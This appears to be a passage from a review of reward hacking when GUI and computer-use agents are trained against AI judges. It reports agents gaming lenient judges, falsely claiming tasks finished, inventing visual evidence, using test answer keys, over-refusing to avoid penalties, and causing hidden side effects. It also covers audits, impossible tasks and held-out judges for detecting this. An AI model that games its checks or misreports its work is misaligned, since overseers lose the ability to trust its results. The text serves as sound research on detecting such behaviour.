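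Models don't exploit every flaw in a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable verifiers, describes three flaws that researchers planted. When the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit the third flaw, which worked only half the time.

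An agent must also come across a flaw before it can exploit it. In one test, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a judge that accepted every answer written without the required box. A model that had been primed to leave out the box began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, without the priming, left out the box only five times in 76,800 answers and never exploited the flaw.

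An agent can discover a reward hack more easily if its demonstrations contain examples of it. *Checking the Checkers* reports on six models that first learned from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. A developer who uses a judge to select a GUI agent's demonstrations could cause the same problem, because the selected set may include failed runs that the judge mistook for successes.

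### A robot that never finished

In the worst case, the agent never completes the real task, and this has happened in robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. A vision-language model was given the task and images of the attempt and judged whether the robot had succeeded. This judgement was the only reward. In five training runs, the reward rose while the robot never completed the task.

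The judge often marked the task as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Robot control differs from operating an app in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show how often GUI agents would do this. But a GUI judge can make the same kind of error when it treats an order summary as proof that the order was placed.

### Judge scores and real success on a computer

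In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent comparison for computer use. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the slide editor Impress and the operating system's own tools. Each run used one judge to supply the reward. OSWorld's code verifier scored the same attempts, but its scores did not affect training. The table shows changes in percentage points over 75 training steps, averaged over the three kinds of task.

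| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in verifier's pass rate | Judge minus verifier, start | Judge minus verifier, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

At the start of training, CUAJudge was stricter than the code verifier, so a developer who checked it only then would have worried about it rejecting successful attempts. By the end it was far more lenient, and the verifier confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement. OS-Themis stayed strict and was hard to exploit, but the agent trained with it learned little.

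On separate test tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 25.1% success when CUAJudge supplied the reward, 30.2% with the code verifier and 31.6% with SeekJudge. But a judge that an agent can exploit doesn't always produce a worse agent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did slightly better with CUAJudge than with the verifier (24.5% against 22.9%), though a difference that small could be chance.

The code verifier can also be wrong. On another set of attempts, Wan and colleagues had a person review 71 disagreements between code checks and a different judge, without knowing which had given each verdict. The person agreed with the judge in 48 cases. Some of CUAJudge's unconfirmed gain may therefore be correct work that the verifier rejected, but this would explain all 25 points only if the agent had learned many valid solutions that the verifier misses.

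Extra screenshots from an attempt may have helped fool CUAJudge, though the pass rates don't show the cause. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues gave the judge increasing numbers of screenshots from an attempt, always including the decisive one, and its precision fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images instead did not cause a similar drop. An agent could in principle raise its score by taking a longer route that produces more screenshots.

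By contrast, ByteDance's developers found no substantial signs of hacking when they inspected their GUI agent's rewards by hand, even though models had judged the web tasks used in training (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025). Reinforcement learning also raised the agent's success on AndroidWorld from 64.6% to 73.3%, although that training did not focus on phone tasks.

ByteDance's judge still accepted a relatively large share of the failures in a test on 300 human-labelled attempts. The report argues that rewarding a failed attempt does more good than harm because it often contains many correct steps. This is plausible when the failures vary, but it wouldn't hold in the kettle example, where rewarding each false finish reinforces skipping the same tap. The report also suggests that judges are safer for agents than for general text because people can define task completion more concretely.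 Wan and colleagues' results with CUAJudge show that a concrete definition isn't enough to make every judge safe.

### Shortcuts in an app

A GUI agent can claim to have finished a task when it hasn't taken the final action. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on attempts from four platforms and found that their main failure was accepting incomplete tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen. A false claim can therefore earn reward, but the paper doesn't show that an agent learned to make such claims in training. Williams and colleagues' simulated booking assistant did learn to make them, but its reward came from users' ratings and it didn't operate a screen.

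An agent can exploit a faulty reward by making a task look finished when it isn't. It might type a message without sending it, or stop on a cart page where the item count includes products added the day before. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in models trained to answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave the right answer about a chart but invented the visual evidence for it. When the reward checked only the format of answers about charts, the reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

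An agent can also exploit a vague request by choosing the easiest interpretation. If a user asks for the cheapest kettle, the agent could sort the first shop's listings by price and stop. A judge that doesn't know about the other shops will accept this, and training will favour it over a real comparison. Yao and colleagues measured a different but related problem, excessive refusal, in a task where the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. With a reward that strongly favoured refusal, an independent judge classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses to clear questions as reward hacking, and 48.1% of its responses to ambiguous ones.

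The refusals are closer to the last shortcut, stopping early to avoid a penalty. Suppose a success scores 1, a wrong order −1 and stopping 0. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time averages −0.4 if it tries, so it scores higher by giving up. Giving up may be what the developer wants for a bank transfer, but it makes the agent useless for a price comparison. This can happen even if the judge makes no errors, because the fault is in the specification. Cursor's coding agent did something similar when it asked questions to put off risky edits.

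In Yao and colleagues' experiment, adding a check of the answer itself reduced hacking on clear questions from 42.6% to 25.5%. A larger model also helped, but with the reward that favoured refusal, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases.

### Updating the judge as the agent changes

If a judge becomes unreliable because the agent behaves in new ways, the developer can train the judge on that behaviour. In the kettle example, if the developer checked 100 accepted attempts midway through training, they would find about 80 false finishes to train the judge on.

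The new labels have to come from something more reliable than the judge. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. The main aim was to save money, since a typical training run needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, costing about $545 in total. A judge trained this way is likely to repeat GPT-4.1's systematic errors.

Successful recordings can supply some reliable labels without anyone reviewing new attempts. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three to ten successful demonstrations short at every point, so every clip that ended before completion was a known failure. A second model then rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce errors on these clips. The search penalized false positives 100 times as heavily as missed successes, which could lead it to a judge that always answered no, so the researchers ran it repeatedly from different starting points.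 They report that the revised instructions led to better robot policies in simulation and also worked on a real robot. A GUI developer could make similar examples by cutting recordings of orders just before the final tap.

Another approach keeps the judge but corrects the reward for its estimated error rates, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does. In the simplest version, for a judge that accepts a share *r* of successes and *f* of failures, the reward is

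$$\hat r = \frac{v - f}{r - f}$$

where *v* is 1 if the judge accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, an accepted attempt scores 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125, so a real success averages 1 and a failure 0.

This version would do nothing in group-based training, because normalising the rewards within each group removes the correction. The study used PPO, a different training method. The error rates also go out of date. In the kettle example, *f* rises from 4% at the start to 44% midway.

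### Making the agent prove its work

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to submit evidence with their final message. The agent points to actions in its record, and the program retrieves each action and the screen that followed, so the agent can't write the evidence itself. If the record contains no proof of success, the agent can take further actions to produce it. After installing a browser extension, for example, it might check the toolbar for the new icon.

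The verifier sees only the evidence the agent submits and must treat anything not shown as not having happened. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 for completing the task. A small penalty for each extra item stops the agent from submitting too many screenshots, and by the end of training the agents submitted about 1.5 items on average.

The table shows success on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks:

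| Model | Before training | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement came from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning added 0.3 to 9.4 points. The main results include no agent trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary judge, so they don't show how much the evidence requirement helped. A language model also decided the final success rates, so it is unclear whether the method reduces hacking.

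The reward has two weaknesses. An agent that falsely claims success but submits relevant evidence keeps the 0.2 even if the verifier rejects the claim, so it loses nothing by trying. The agent also chooses what the verifier sees. It can show the kettle in the cart and leave out the step where it deleted something else. The developer therefore still needs a separate check for side effects.

Requiring evidence can increase reward hacking if the evidence is poorly checked. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding visual evidence verified by a keyword search led to more hacking than rewarding correct answers alone. Having a vision-language model check the evidence reduced hacking.

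### Checking the final state

A verifier can also look for proof on the device, as ProRe does. *VeriCUA* (2026) explores similarly but never changes the environment it is checking. It abstains when a recording contains no evidence for a requirement, which is safer than guessing. But it needs tens of model and tool calls per attempt, about ten times as many as a simple judge.

Checking the final state catches a missing order, but it can miss what the agent did along the way. *CUA-Gym* (2026) acknowledges that its code checks can't tell a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. If an agent deletes a meeting and creates an identical one, the calendar looks right, but the guests may have received a cancellation.

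### Audits and a judge kept out of training

A person who reviews accepted attempts can find shortcuts that nobody thought to check for. If 5% of accepted attempts are false successes, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise it, and may need access to the account to do so. Repeating the audit during training matters more than making the first one large, because a shortcut may be very rare at the start.

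Impossible tasks offer an easy way to detect reward exploitation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software agents that found the answer key to their own tests. One test case was impossible to pass legitimately, but the runs that used the answer key passed it and scored 100% overall, while the other runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A developer of GUI agents could include impossible tasks, such as RealMobile's search for a series rated 10 out of 10, and investigate whenever the judge accepts an agent's claim to have found one.

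A second judge, kept out of training, can check the reward on live apps, as the code verifier did in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Yao and colleagues used a much larger model as the second judge. For the smallest model trained with the reward that favoured refusal, the reward rose while the judge's rating of its responses fell by about one point on a ten-point scale.

They also separated new failures from old ones. For each question, they compared the responses from before and after reinforcement learning, then looked only at cases where the reward had gone up. In several settings, hacking was more common in these cases than across all responses, which suggests that training had created new failures. The same comparison would work for a GUI agent if the developer keeps the earlier version and runs both versions on the same tasks.

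A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *CUARewardBench*, three judges marked the same nine failed attempts as successful, and an agent that learned to fail in similar ways would raise all three scores. The second judge also loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions of the agent, because the chosen version will tend to be one the judge overrates. Human labels on fresh attempts are a better basis for that choice.
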